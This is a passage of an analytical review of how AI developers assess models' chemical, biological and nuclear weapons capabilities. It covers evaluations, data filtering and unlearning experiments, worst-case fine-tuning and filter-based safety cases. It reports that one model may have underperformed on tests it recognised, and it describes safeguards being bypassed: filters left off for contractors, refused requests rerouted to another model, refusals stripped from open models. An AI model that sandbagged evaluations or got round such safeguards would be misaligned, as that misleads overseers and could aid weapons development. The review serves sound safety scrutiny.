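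Anthropic's results give this some support. In a second version of the test, Mythos 5.1 had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight reports from another model's earlier attempts, and it improved on every measure. The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the larger budget rather than the reports. Mythos 5.1 had already matched the best people on the smaller budget, so a higher score would not have changed the verdict much. But if a model failed a test on a similarly small budget, the developer could wrongly conclude that it lacked the ability.

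The most widely applicable criticism is that Anthropic disclosed no assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities by an outside organisation, although outside experts had taken part in its own exercises. The company had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to test for other risks, such as acting autonomously. The reviewers found the lack of a disclosed outside assessment highly concerning, because the verdict relied on subjective ratings and Anthropic had itself said it was less confident in it. They suggested that an outside assessor could at least see all the unpublished evidence, question the company and publish a conclusion.

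SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra found a fault in the model's safeguards in time for OpenAI to fix it before release. SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026, three weeks before the release, and chose its own methods. It received several versions, including one without biological safeguards. It found the model highly capable, with gains on some tests and losses on others, and no clear jump from earlier models. It also found that one early version, with its filters off, refused only about 2% of a set of hazardous requests that previous versions had always refused. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The low refusal rate was a failure of the safeguards and doesn't show whether the model was capable of helping someone develop weapons.

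Three weeks is still too short for a test that depends on finding an unfamiliar way to use a model. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings four days after getting access and its final report four days before the public release.

### Anthropic's verdicts since 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, a stricter set of protections than it had used before, because of the risk that the model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds develop weapons of mass destruction. In a passage that Ho and Berg quote, Anthropic said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", but it didn't say that the model could give such help. It called the protections precautionary and provisional. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic's approach was largely justified.

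The decision put the burden of proof on the developer, as supporters of the red lines want. Anthropic could not show that the model lacked the capability, so it acted as though the model had it. Since then, none of Anthropic's verdicts on its leading models has depended on showing that they can't help novices.

In February 2026, a new version of the company's policy made such demonstrations less central. *Section 2*, an online summary of the tests of Claude Mythos Preview, says the new policy puts less emphasis on determining whether a model has reached capability thresholds and more on overall risk, which Anthropic assesses in regular risk reports. Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic evaluated under this policy.

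There is a good argument for the change, because the tests had stopped giving clear results and the public cares about the risk that remains after safeguards. But outsiders also learn less about the models themselves. Anthropic says that when it already has the protections for a threshold in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed that threshold. It may also skip demanding work such as uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. An open-weight developer that wanted to know how dangerous a similar model would be without safeguards might find less and less public evidence.

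CB-2 is the threshold for which Anthropic still argues that its models lack the capability. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross it, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It described the catastrophic risk from novel weapons as low, with significant uncertainty, but higher than for any previous Anthropic model.

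Anthropic classified models as having CB-1 capabilities when it couldn't tell whether they did, but it classified Mythos 5 as below CB-2 despite being unsure. It restricted access to advanced biology anyway, and those restrictions matter more to the public than the label. The "below CB-2" classification is a best estimate of what the model can do, so it is weaker evidence of incapability than the wording suggests.

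Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November. According to system card passages quoted by Mowshowitz, teams worked on two new research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals, with 16 participants on each. Thirteen participants in the first and 14 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. No report from these exercises has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic described the model as very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging whether an idea was new.

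Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The June estimate for Mythos 5 was 72.5 days, but on a different task, so it doesn't show that the newer models save less time. Outsiders can't use these figures to see how quickly the models are approaching the threshold unless the task stays the same from one release to the next.

Mowshowitz describes the process as collecting a lot of data and then going by "vibes". That is a bit unfair to the testers, who give specific reasons for their verdict.

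### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's verdicts follow a similar pattern. In July 2026, it treated all three of its GPT-5.6 models as High for biological and chemical risk, meaning that it does not assume they are unable to help novices. It gave the same rating to GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November. OpenAI claims only that these models fall short of Critical, the threshold for novel threats and for systems that could work alone. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the tests of each threshold.

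The newer tests are meant to measure research ability instead of knowledge. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several. In one, the model predicts the results of 21 experiments that seven academics had run but not published, so it can't have memorised the answers. In another, the model carries out several weeks of laboratory work in a simulation, using harmless organisms. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for a concerning result in the simulation. Until the company sets one, the simulation's results can't support a verdict, though early results may help it choose the threshold.

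OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of Astra without safeguards would reveal sensitive, unpublished ideas about biological threats. They reported that it "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". Anthropic's testers found the same, and matching results from two companies' panels are better evidence than the results of either panel alone.

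However, the experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialised knowledge who is looking for ideas. The result is therefore evidence about that kind of user. It can't show what a specialist would get from the same model with a week of careful prompting, and the Critical threshold mainly concerns specialists. OpenAI has not published the details because it believes they could draw attention to dangerous ideas.

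In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the same system card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on the tests for High and slightly better on those for Critical. Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests. Mowshowitz worries that it may have underperformed, and doubts that it belongs in the Critical category but is not confident that it doesn't. The slight fall in scores on the High tests should be explained, since Astra is newer and generally stronger than its predecessor, though the fall may just be noise.

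Google DeepMind compares its models with "critical capability levels", which it defines as the lowest levels of capability at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In November 2025, it judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its CBRN uplift level. That judgment is now a year old and doesn't apply to the company's later models.

| Date | Model | Developer's verdict on weapons capabilities |
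|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Significant help to people with basic training not ruled out |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Below CBRN uplift level 1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2, but much less clearly than earlier models |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Treated as High |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2 |
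| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Below CB-2 |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Below CB-2 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | High; below Critical |

Outsiders can't use the verdicts to rank the models, because the companies define their thresholds differently. Ho and Berg found that outsiders also rarely learn how one company's model would do on another company's private tests, so they can't use those tests to rank the models either.

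Shared benchmarks make models easier to compare. On SecureBio's chart of VCT results, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are close together at the top. But a high score on these tests is ambiguous, so they are better evidence that two models are similar than of how dangerous either one is.

### Nuclear and radiological tests

There is much less public evidence on nuclear and radiological weapons than on biological and chemical ones. The benchmarks that Ho and Berg found most often in companies' reports cover biology and chemistry, as do Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds. Readers can learn almost nothing from the leading models' published scores about whether those models could help with a nuclear weapon.

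Some testing takes place in secret. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, to assess its models for nuclear and radiological risks. Anthropic does not publish the results. To protect classified information, the agency gives Anthropic only high-level findings and guidance, so the company doesn't see all the evidence about its own models.

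The secrecy is better justified than most corporate secrecy. A good test question about nuclear weapons shows which details matter, and a marking scheme contains the answers. Even a score can reveal information: if an agency announced that a model had answered a particular question correctly, it would confirm an answer that anyone with access to the model could ask for. US law also treats some information about nuclear weapons as classified regardless of who produced it, so a researcher without a security clearance who got such an answer from a model might have no lawful way to publish it.

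As a result, outsiders can't check any of the steps in an inability argument. They don't know which routes to a weapon the testers considered, how hard the testers tried or what counted as failure. If the agency said only that a model had passed, the public would have to trust the agency, as it has to trust a company that gives its own verdict. The agency has more relevant expertise than the company and less to gain from the model's release, although a government that wants its country's AI industry to succeed also has some stake in the result.

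An agency could publish more without revealing weapons information. It could say how many people tested the model and for how long, whether they had a version without safeguards, and whether they could retrain it. It could report how often the same testers detected the capability in a model they had deliberately trained to have it. Reviewers with security clearances from a different part of government could then check the classified evidence and publish whether they agreed.

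Tests on radiological weapons need less secrecy, because much of the relevant physics is in ordinary textbooks. But a model trained on textbooks will have learned that physics, which makes a claim that it can't help less plausible. It is more useful to test whether the model helps with anything beyond the physics, though a public test would have to avoid listing the practical problems an attacker needs to solve.

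## Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

Anthropic and OpenAI no longer try to show that their leading models are unable to help novices with known weapons. A developer who still wanted to show this could try to build a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge, either by keeping it out of the training data or by removing it after training.

A model might fail a biology test only because nobody found the right prompt, so the failure alone doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. If the developer can also show that the training data contained nothing on the subject, there is a separate reason to think that the model failed for lack of knowledge.

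### Filtering and unlearning

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, when it learns to predict the next word across a collection of text. Data filtering removes documents about a dangerous subject from that collection before training starts. The collection is too large for people to read, so developers use a classifier to score each document and discard those that score above a chosen threshold.

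Dangerous documents are rare, so most of the documents that even a good classifier discards are harmless. Suppose a collection of a billion documents includes 100,000 dangerous ones, and the classifier catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The developer would discard about ten million harmless documents to remove 95,000 dangerous ones, and the model would still train on the 5,000 the classifier missed.

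Those 5,000 could matter, because models can learn from short fragments of text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, which learned some basic French from short French phrases in its English training documents.

Unlearning adjusts a trained model's parameters so that it does badly on one subject but keeps its other abilities. This is much cheaper than training a new model, but researchers have often recovered the knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove. Filtering the training data is therefore a better basis for claiming that a model is incapable.

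In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained pairs of models from scratch, one with and one without the documents that their classifier flagged as harmful information about CBRN weapons. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous science, where guessing would score 25%, filtering lowered the score from 33.7% to 30.8%. This cut the model's margin over guessing by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8, with no significant loss on any of the harmless tests. The effect is real but small, and the unfiltered model wasn't much of a threat, since it scored only 8.7 points above guessing.

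They also found that a more accurate classifier doesn't always make a better filter. The classifier that was best at sorting sample documents slightly raised the model's score on the hazardous questions when they added it as a second check. Language models had written the samples, so real documents may have been harder to judge. A developer probably has to train a model on the filtered data to find out whether the filter works.

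### The Deep Ignorance experiment

The best-known evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on the whole collection of text and the others on versions without documents on the parts of biology most relevant to weapons.

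The filter first checked each document against a list of specialist terms. About 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern and passed. The strictest version discarded all the others, while a milder one used a classifier to keep some harmless documents for the last stage of training. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with the biology questions in WMDP, the benchmark that Ho and Berg compared to a science quiz. Someone who always picked the longest answer would score 46% on these questions, so the team dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. It also ran a harder version in which models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

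Filtering caused no observed decline in unrelated abilities, such as general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. It also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on relevant text (about 300 million tokens), more than ten times as much as the best protections that developers add after pre-training.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried mixing in documents with false information about biological threats, hoping this would make it even harder to teach the model the correct information later. They found no convincing benefit, and the false documents often raised the models' scores.

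The researchers acknowledge the experiment's limits. The models handled only text, were not trained as chatbots and were weaker than other open models of their size. The researchers used a multiple-choice benchmark as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, which avoided the difficult task of defining it. They also warn that others might find better ways to extract the information.

The most important limitation is probably that the unfiltered model wasn't dangerous either. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once it answered about half of the original WMDP questions correctly. The experiment is good evidence that filtering can keep a small model from learning a set of facts, but it can't show that filtering would bring a powerful model's uplift below a regulator's limit.

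### Tests at other sizes

Several groups ran similar experiments in 2026 on a wider range of model sizes, but their largest language model had 5 billion parameters, so none was larger than the models in Deep Ignorance. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the Deep Ignorance models.

Small models can't do anything dangerous enough to measure, so Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep it out of their models while preserving biology. When they removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents, it did as well as an unfiltered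 model trained with about one-thirtieth. The model trained without the medical words and phrases scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did not do noticeably worse in other subjects.

The effect grew with model size. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

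A method called GRAM keeps the dangerous text in the training data but confines what the model learns from it to separate modules, which the developer can later delete. Researchers tested it with one module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data. This is one of the few public experiments on removing nuclear knowledge, but it measured how well the model predicted research papers, not whether it could help with a weapon.

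A company that used GRAM could train a model once, then delete the virology module from the public version and keep it in a version for approved laboratories. The public version would then truly lack the ability that module provided, even if somebody stole or published its weights. But the company would still have the complete model, which a thief could steal instead. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic's account of the same research, states that Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so.

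*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with suppression. At regular intervals during pre-training, the researchers made the model worse at predicting some of the documents they had filtered out. They again used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and measured how much further training the model needed to predict medical text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. Compared with filtering alone, adding suppression tripled that amount in their smallest model and increased it 20-fold in their largest, which had about a billion parameters.

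The results are encouraging because protections often get weaker as models improve, and these appear to get stronger. But medicine is a large and distinctive subject, so the results may not carry over to other subjects. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a leading model, and outsiders can't tell how much filtering the large companies do. Stella Biderman, one of the Deep Ignorance researchers, told Fortune (2025), "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it". In her view, the companies keep pre-training details secret because of competition and copyright.

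### Biological models

Filtering training data is already the usual safeguard for specialised biological models. Evo 2's developers trained their genome model without viruses that infect complex organisms such as animals and plants. ESM3-open's developers left a large set of viral proteins out of their protein model's training data.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral data. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered ones on viral proteins and about as well on everything else, and the difference grew with model size.

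Further training on the missing data almost entirely restored the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't a robust safeguard by itself, and that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary.

They do see some hope in controlling data, because the models seemed to need examples from a particular family of viruses to predict its proteins well. If that is true of other biological models, restricting a small amount of data could have a fairly precise effect.

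Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and their cost estimate leaves out the work of finding and preparing data. They also measured scientific predictions, which nobody can yet convert into a level of risk. These limitations matter less for an inability argument than the low cost of reversal, because developers usually publish the weights of such models.

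### Kimi K3.1 Pro

A recent example of removal in a very large model comes from cybersecurity. In October 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of Kimi K3. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training before the open release. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version without these cuts and 33.3% for Kimi K3.

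Without the cuts, the new model would have scored 57.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. They look more effective when measured by the share of tasks the model couldn't solve, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But an attacker with the released model can still do far more than one with Kimi K3, the older model. Kimi K3 was already strong. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI, found that it outperformed the open-weight model with the best cyber skills as of June 2026.

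InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would push the limits of cyber capability. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model from DeepSeek had scored 85.7% on the same test, so the release met that aim. Moonshot's claim was about marginal risk, and it didn't claim that the model was unable to hack.

The case is only a partial test of filtering. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. It had therefore probably learned a good deal about software flaws before Moonshot did the filtering. Moonshot also wanted to keep the model's general programming skills, which are useful for hacking too.

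### Whether removal can keep up

The experiments with small models suggest that filtering gets more effective with scale, but Kimi K3.1 Pro became much better at hacking despite the filtering. Both can be true, because filtering may slow a model's progress in a subject without stopping it.

Suppose a model's error on a dangerous subject falls as its developer spends more computing, C, on training. For an unfiltered model the error is C⁻ᵃ, and for a filtered one it is C⁻ᵇ, where b is smaller than a. The units are such that the two models do equally well when C is 1. The filtered model then does as well as an unfiltered one that used only

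C′ = C^(b/a)

Let b/a be 0.6, an invented figure.

| Computing used, C | Equivalent for an unfiltered model, C′ | Slowdown, C ÷ C′ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 10³ | 100 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁶ | 10,000 |

C′ has risen a thousandfold, so the filtered model has become much more capable, even though a researcher who looks at the last column will report that filtering has become a hundred times as effective. If a model becomes dangerous when C′ reaches 10⁶, filtering delays that point from C = 10⁶ to C = 10¹⁰. Filtering prevents the model from becoming dangerous only if b is zero, meaning that nothing the model learns from other subjects carries over.

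Maiwald and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On one test of predictions about viral proteins, the unfiltered model's score rose by 0.196 from the smallest size to the largest. The filtered model's score rose by 0.071, or 36% as much (interval 13% to 60%), even though its training data contained no viral proteins.

A developer could respond by filtering more widely with each model generation, but Maiwald and colleagues found diminishing returns. Excluding 42 times as many entries from a mid-sized model's training data reduced its performance on viral proteins by only about 1.6 times as much.

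A long delay may still be valuable because it gives other people time to prepare. But it doesn't let the developer claim that the model is permanently incapable, which is the claim required if the weights are published.

### Facts from elsewhere

A filtered model can also get the missing facts from its user. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the summary.

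O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model finds such text with a search tool, a person could use the same tool directly. This argument is persuasive when the answer is in a single paragraph, as in their test, but less so when someone has to combine many papers. Their test doesn't show whether a filtered model could help with that, because finding an answer in a short passage requires little background knowledge. A model that had never read any virology might be quite bad at judging twenty virology papers.

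This weakness can be useful in a hosted model, because the developer could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive papers only for trusted scientists.

A more capable model might also work out the missing facts. A 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, a journal from the US Military Academy at West Point, argues that we should assume all leading models will eventually have enough knowledge and reasoning ability to help terrorists, unless safeguards stop them. A model that can reason like a PhD chemist will understand explosives, because both require the same competence.

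How much of the removed knowledge a model can work out by reasoning depends on the kind of fact. A good enough reasoner can derive the consequences of known chemistry, but can't deduce the result of an experiment that could have come out either way. Filtering should therefore stay effective longer for measurements and practical details than for general principles. The published experiments can't settle the question because they used models too small to reason well.

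The overlap with useful science is just as much of a problem. Vaccine researchers need to know how viruses cause disease, and a model without that knowledge would help them less. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering out medical documents raised a measure of error by 1.27 on medical questions and by 0.44, about a third as much, on biology questions. It hardly affected more distant subjects. Adding suppression was more selective, raising error by 4.09 on medical questions and 0.59 on biology questions.

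Weapons knowledge is a narrower target than medicine, so removing it should do less damage to the model. But a narrower filter leaves in more of the surrounding biology and chemistry that is relevant to weapons. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

### The cost of putting it back

For an open-weight model, the usable standard is that making it dangerous should take about as much work as building a dangerous model without it. The experiments allow a rough comparison by measuring further training as a share of the original training.

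| Experiment | What the researchers removed | Result of further training | Share of the original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | Weapons-related biology | Withstood about 300 million tokens | 0.06% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion parameters, filtering alone | Medicine | Recovered after 0.10 million tokens | 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion parameters, with suppression | Medicine | Recovered after 2.09 million tokens | 0.01% |
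| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | Viral proteins | Recovered within 1.4 billion tokens | 0.4% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the researchers defined recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues tested models on exam questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well models predicted medical text, an ability that may come back sooner. But every share is below half a percent, so none of these models comes close to meeting the standard. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in Deep Ignorance would cost less than $100 in computing.

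Defenders of filtering reply that computing is the wrong measure of difficulty. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens of further training isn't very much, and that someone who can do that can probably do more. They think the harder part may be finding good training material. WMDP and its accompanying documents, which are fairly harmless, cost more than $200,000 to make. Dangerous material could be harder to assemble, because whoever assembled it would need to know what was relevant and correct.

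This is a good argument about novices. Someone who can choose and check the material needed to restore the model already knows much of what they could learn from it, so the restored model helps them less. A novice can't choose or check that material, and would be left with a model that lacks the knowledge. Even a partial gap in the model's knowledge therefore makes attackers spend more time and money, and some of them will give up or make mistakes that lead to their arrest.

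The argument is weaker if attackers can share modified models, because one capable group might restore the knowledge and publish a version that novices could simply download. People have already published versions of many open models with the refusals removed. Restoring specialised knowledge takes more skill than removing refusals, so fewer people could do it, but only one group would need to succeed and publish the result.

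O'Brien, the lead researcher on Deep Ignorance, has since warned that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, and he worries that companies treat it as a robust solution. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

### OpenAI's worst-case test

If people can restore knowledge that was removed from an open-weight model, its developer needs to know how dangerous the model would be after an attempt to do so. OpenAI tried to find out before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025.

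In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed the larger model's refusals and used OpenAI's own training methods to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who was technically skilled and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They then compared the modified model with other companies' open models and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model.

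The modified model did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold. In biology, it was at best slightly ahead of existing open models. SecureBio ran some of the biology tests and found the model about level with o3 on average. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models but wouldn't substantially advance them, which contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

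The test is much more informative than checking whether the released version refuses, and it narrows the elicitation gap by giving the testers a substantial budget. It also found that modest data removal had done little. OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's pre-training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved several biological datasets, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that halving. The two models differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but half of a large biology collection still gives a model a great deal of biology to learn from.

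The verdict depended heavily on which other models were available. Wallace and colleagues didn't give the competing open models the same extra training as gpt-oss, so the true gap was probably even smaller than the measured one. This supports the claim that the release added little risk, but it also means the other models were more dangerous than their scores suggested.

The comparison with o3 is the part that resembles an inability argument, because it ties the worst case to a fixed threshold. The argument worked in 2025 because the model was weak enough. OpenAI now rates its leading models High, so it could use this argument to justify publishing the weights of one of them only if removing dangerous knowledge brought the model below the threshold and kept it there after a determined attacker had tried to undo the removal.

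## Claims of safety that do not rest on inability

Until spring 2025, the leading AI companies said that their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI said that their most powerful models might have them, as Stein-Perlman (2025) noted in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. They released the models anyway, arguing that safeguards would stop extremists from misusing them and security would stop extremists from stealing them.

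The evidence for these new claims varied by company. Stein-Perlman thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their filters were robust, though not a full safety case. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its filters, and Stein-Perlman found xAI's claims dubious.

### The argument from safeguards

A safety case of this kind accepts that the model may be able to give substantial help. For a hosted model, it runs roughly as follows:

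1. People who would misuse the model can reach it only through services that the developer controls.
2. The safeguards are running on all of those services.
3. The safeguards block the help that matters, even when users try to get around them.
4. The help that still gets through makes little difference, partly because a weapons project also needs materials, equipment and skill.
5. When a safeguard fails, the developer notices and repairs it before anyone can make much use of the failure.
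6. Therefore, the model adds little to the risk.

Suppose an attacker would gain an uplift of u from unrestricted use of the model, and v from whatever it provides with the safeguards working. If the attacker has a chance q of getting past the safeguards, the average uplift is

q × u + (1 − q) × v

With invented figures of 10 percentage points for u, 0.1 points for v and 2% for q, this comes to about 0.3 points. An inability argument requires evidence that u is small, while a safeguard-based argument can accept a large u if there is evidence that q and v are small. The safeguard-based argument still includes a claim about inability, because v depends on what the model can't do for someone who asks only permitted questions.

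The two arguments also differ in how they can fail, because q depends on the developer's staff, software and customers. One wrong setting can raise q from 2% to 100% overnight, even if the model doesn't change. No test before release can establish what q will be for the following year. q may also depend on competitors. In 2025, according to Stein-Perlman, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all allowed weaker safeguards if other companies didn't adopt similar ones.

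### Anthropic's version

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic made this argument in detail for Claude Opus 4.6 and known chemical and biological weapons. Filters checked requests and answers in real time, and the company vetted the customers it exempted from them. It paid up to $45,000 to anyone who reported a new, general way around the filters, and more than 100 people a month were looking for one.

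Anthropic's central assumption was that a non-expert's weapons project would take months and require dozens of questions, so an attacker would need a lasting way around the filters. It had earlier predicted that a highly effective, publicly known method would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. By February it hadn't learned of any such method since the improved filters began running in May 2025, although it had taken longer than it hoped to fix weaknesses that testers reported privately.

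Suppose such a method were available on one day in ten, at random. Someone who needed help every day for two months would get it on about six days, but someone who needed a single answer would have a 96% chance of at least one opportunity within a month (1 − 0.9³⁰). Anthropic admits that it would be less confident in its safeguards if short conversations gave significant uplift. Mowshowitz considers such uplift plausible in another commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), because a group may be stuck on one problem.

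Anthropic still argued that its weaker models were safe because they were not capable enough. In a trial that gave people two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high as those with only the internet, compared with 2.53 times for Opus 4. Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 under lighter protections, on the grounds that such models would contribute little catastrophic risk even if attackers had full access to them. Sonnet 4 did provide some help, so this was a judgement about how much help is acceptable.

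Anthropic's security claim also has a stated exception. The company said most attackers would find it difficult to steal the model's weights, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers. In August, it disclosed an internal model that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it has no current plans to release the model externally. Customers can't misuse a model that is kept in-house, but a thief still could, and thezvi notes that Anthropic's security standard still excludes attacks by states.

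### Eleven months without filters

The second premise was false for some of Anthropic's traffic. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company disclosed that from May 2025 until April 2026 its biological filters had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), about 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, and by Anthropic's account many vendors' checks were too weak to keep out even the relatively unskilled attackers that the CB-1 threshold covers.

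A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. The fifth premise failed too, because the company's reviewers never received a record of this traffic. With the invented figures above, an attacker among the contractors would have had an uplift of 10 points instead of 0.3.

Anthropic later used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message people had sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Finding only 62 others among 133 million exchanges is fairly good evidence against widespread misuse. It is weaker evidence against misuse by a single careful attacker, whose questions might look like ordinary science.

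The episode weakened the safety case by more than the 62 transcripts alone would. In February, while the filters were off for these contractors, Anthropic had rated the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible". Its February report described regular tests that sent the same prompts through three platforms to check that the filters behaved consistently, but those tests had not exposed the gap. In August, Anthropic changed its February rating to "low". According to thezvi, the company mainly worried that it might have made similar mistakes elsewhere, which seems the right concern.

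The August report also described a smaller incident, in which a few contractors obtained unrestricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low.

### Five research projects

The third and fourth premises concern what happens when the filters are running. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic presents the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers get around its access controls to do dual-use work, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. It does not claim that the scientists intended harm or that the cases show an imminent threat.

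In the first case, the filters blocked every request for help with a grant application that proposed risky research on a virus. Anthropic traced the requests to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer its models. It banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. For requests that Claude would refuse, the platform used a more permissive model from another company. The filters limited Claude's help but may not have reduced the total AI help the scientists received.

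In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters on the stronger models confined the work to two of Anthropic's weakest models, which gave limited and mostly clerical help. The filters worked as the company intended, but the protection also depended on the weak models being poor at expert biology.

The filters did not stop the other three projects. A customer of a reselling service had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the research was about weakening a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The last two projects concerned venoms and toxins, mostly with medical aims. Anthropic says its filter let this work through by design, because the filter is meant to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential.

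These five cases can't show how often the safeguards fail, because Anthropic chose them as notable examples. None of them involved Fable or Mythos. The company found about 35 research efforts in 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, and most were ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic concludes that a filter can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work, and that the most advanced biological capabilities can be offered safely only through programmes for trusted users. Checking who people are and where they work is probably better than judging each request alone. But a historical example in Anthropic's report suggests that these checks could miss people who don't know they are working on weapons. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed that their work was basic or defensive science. Someone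 vetting them could have found them qualified, sincere and attached to a real institute.

### The cost of blocking too much

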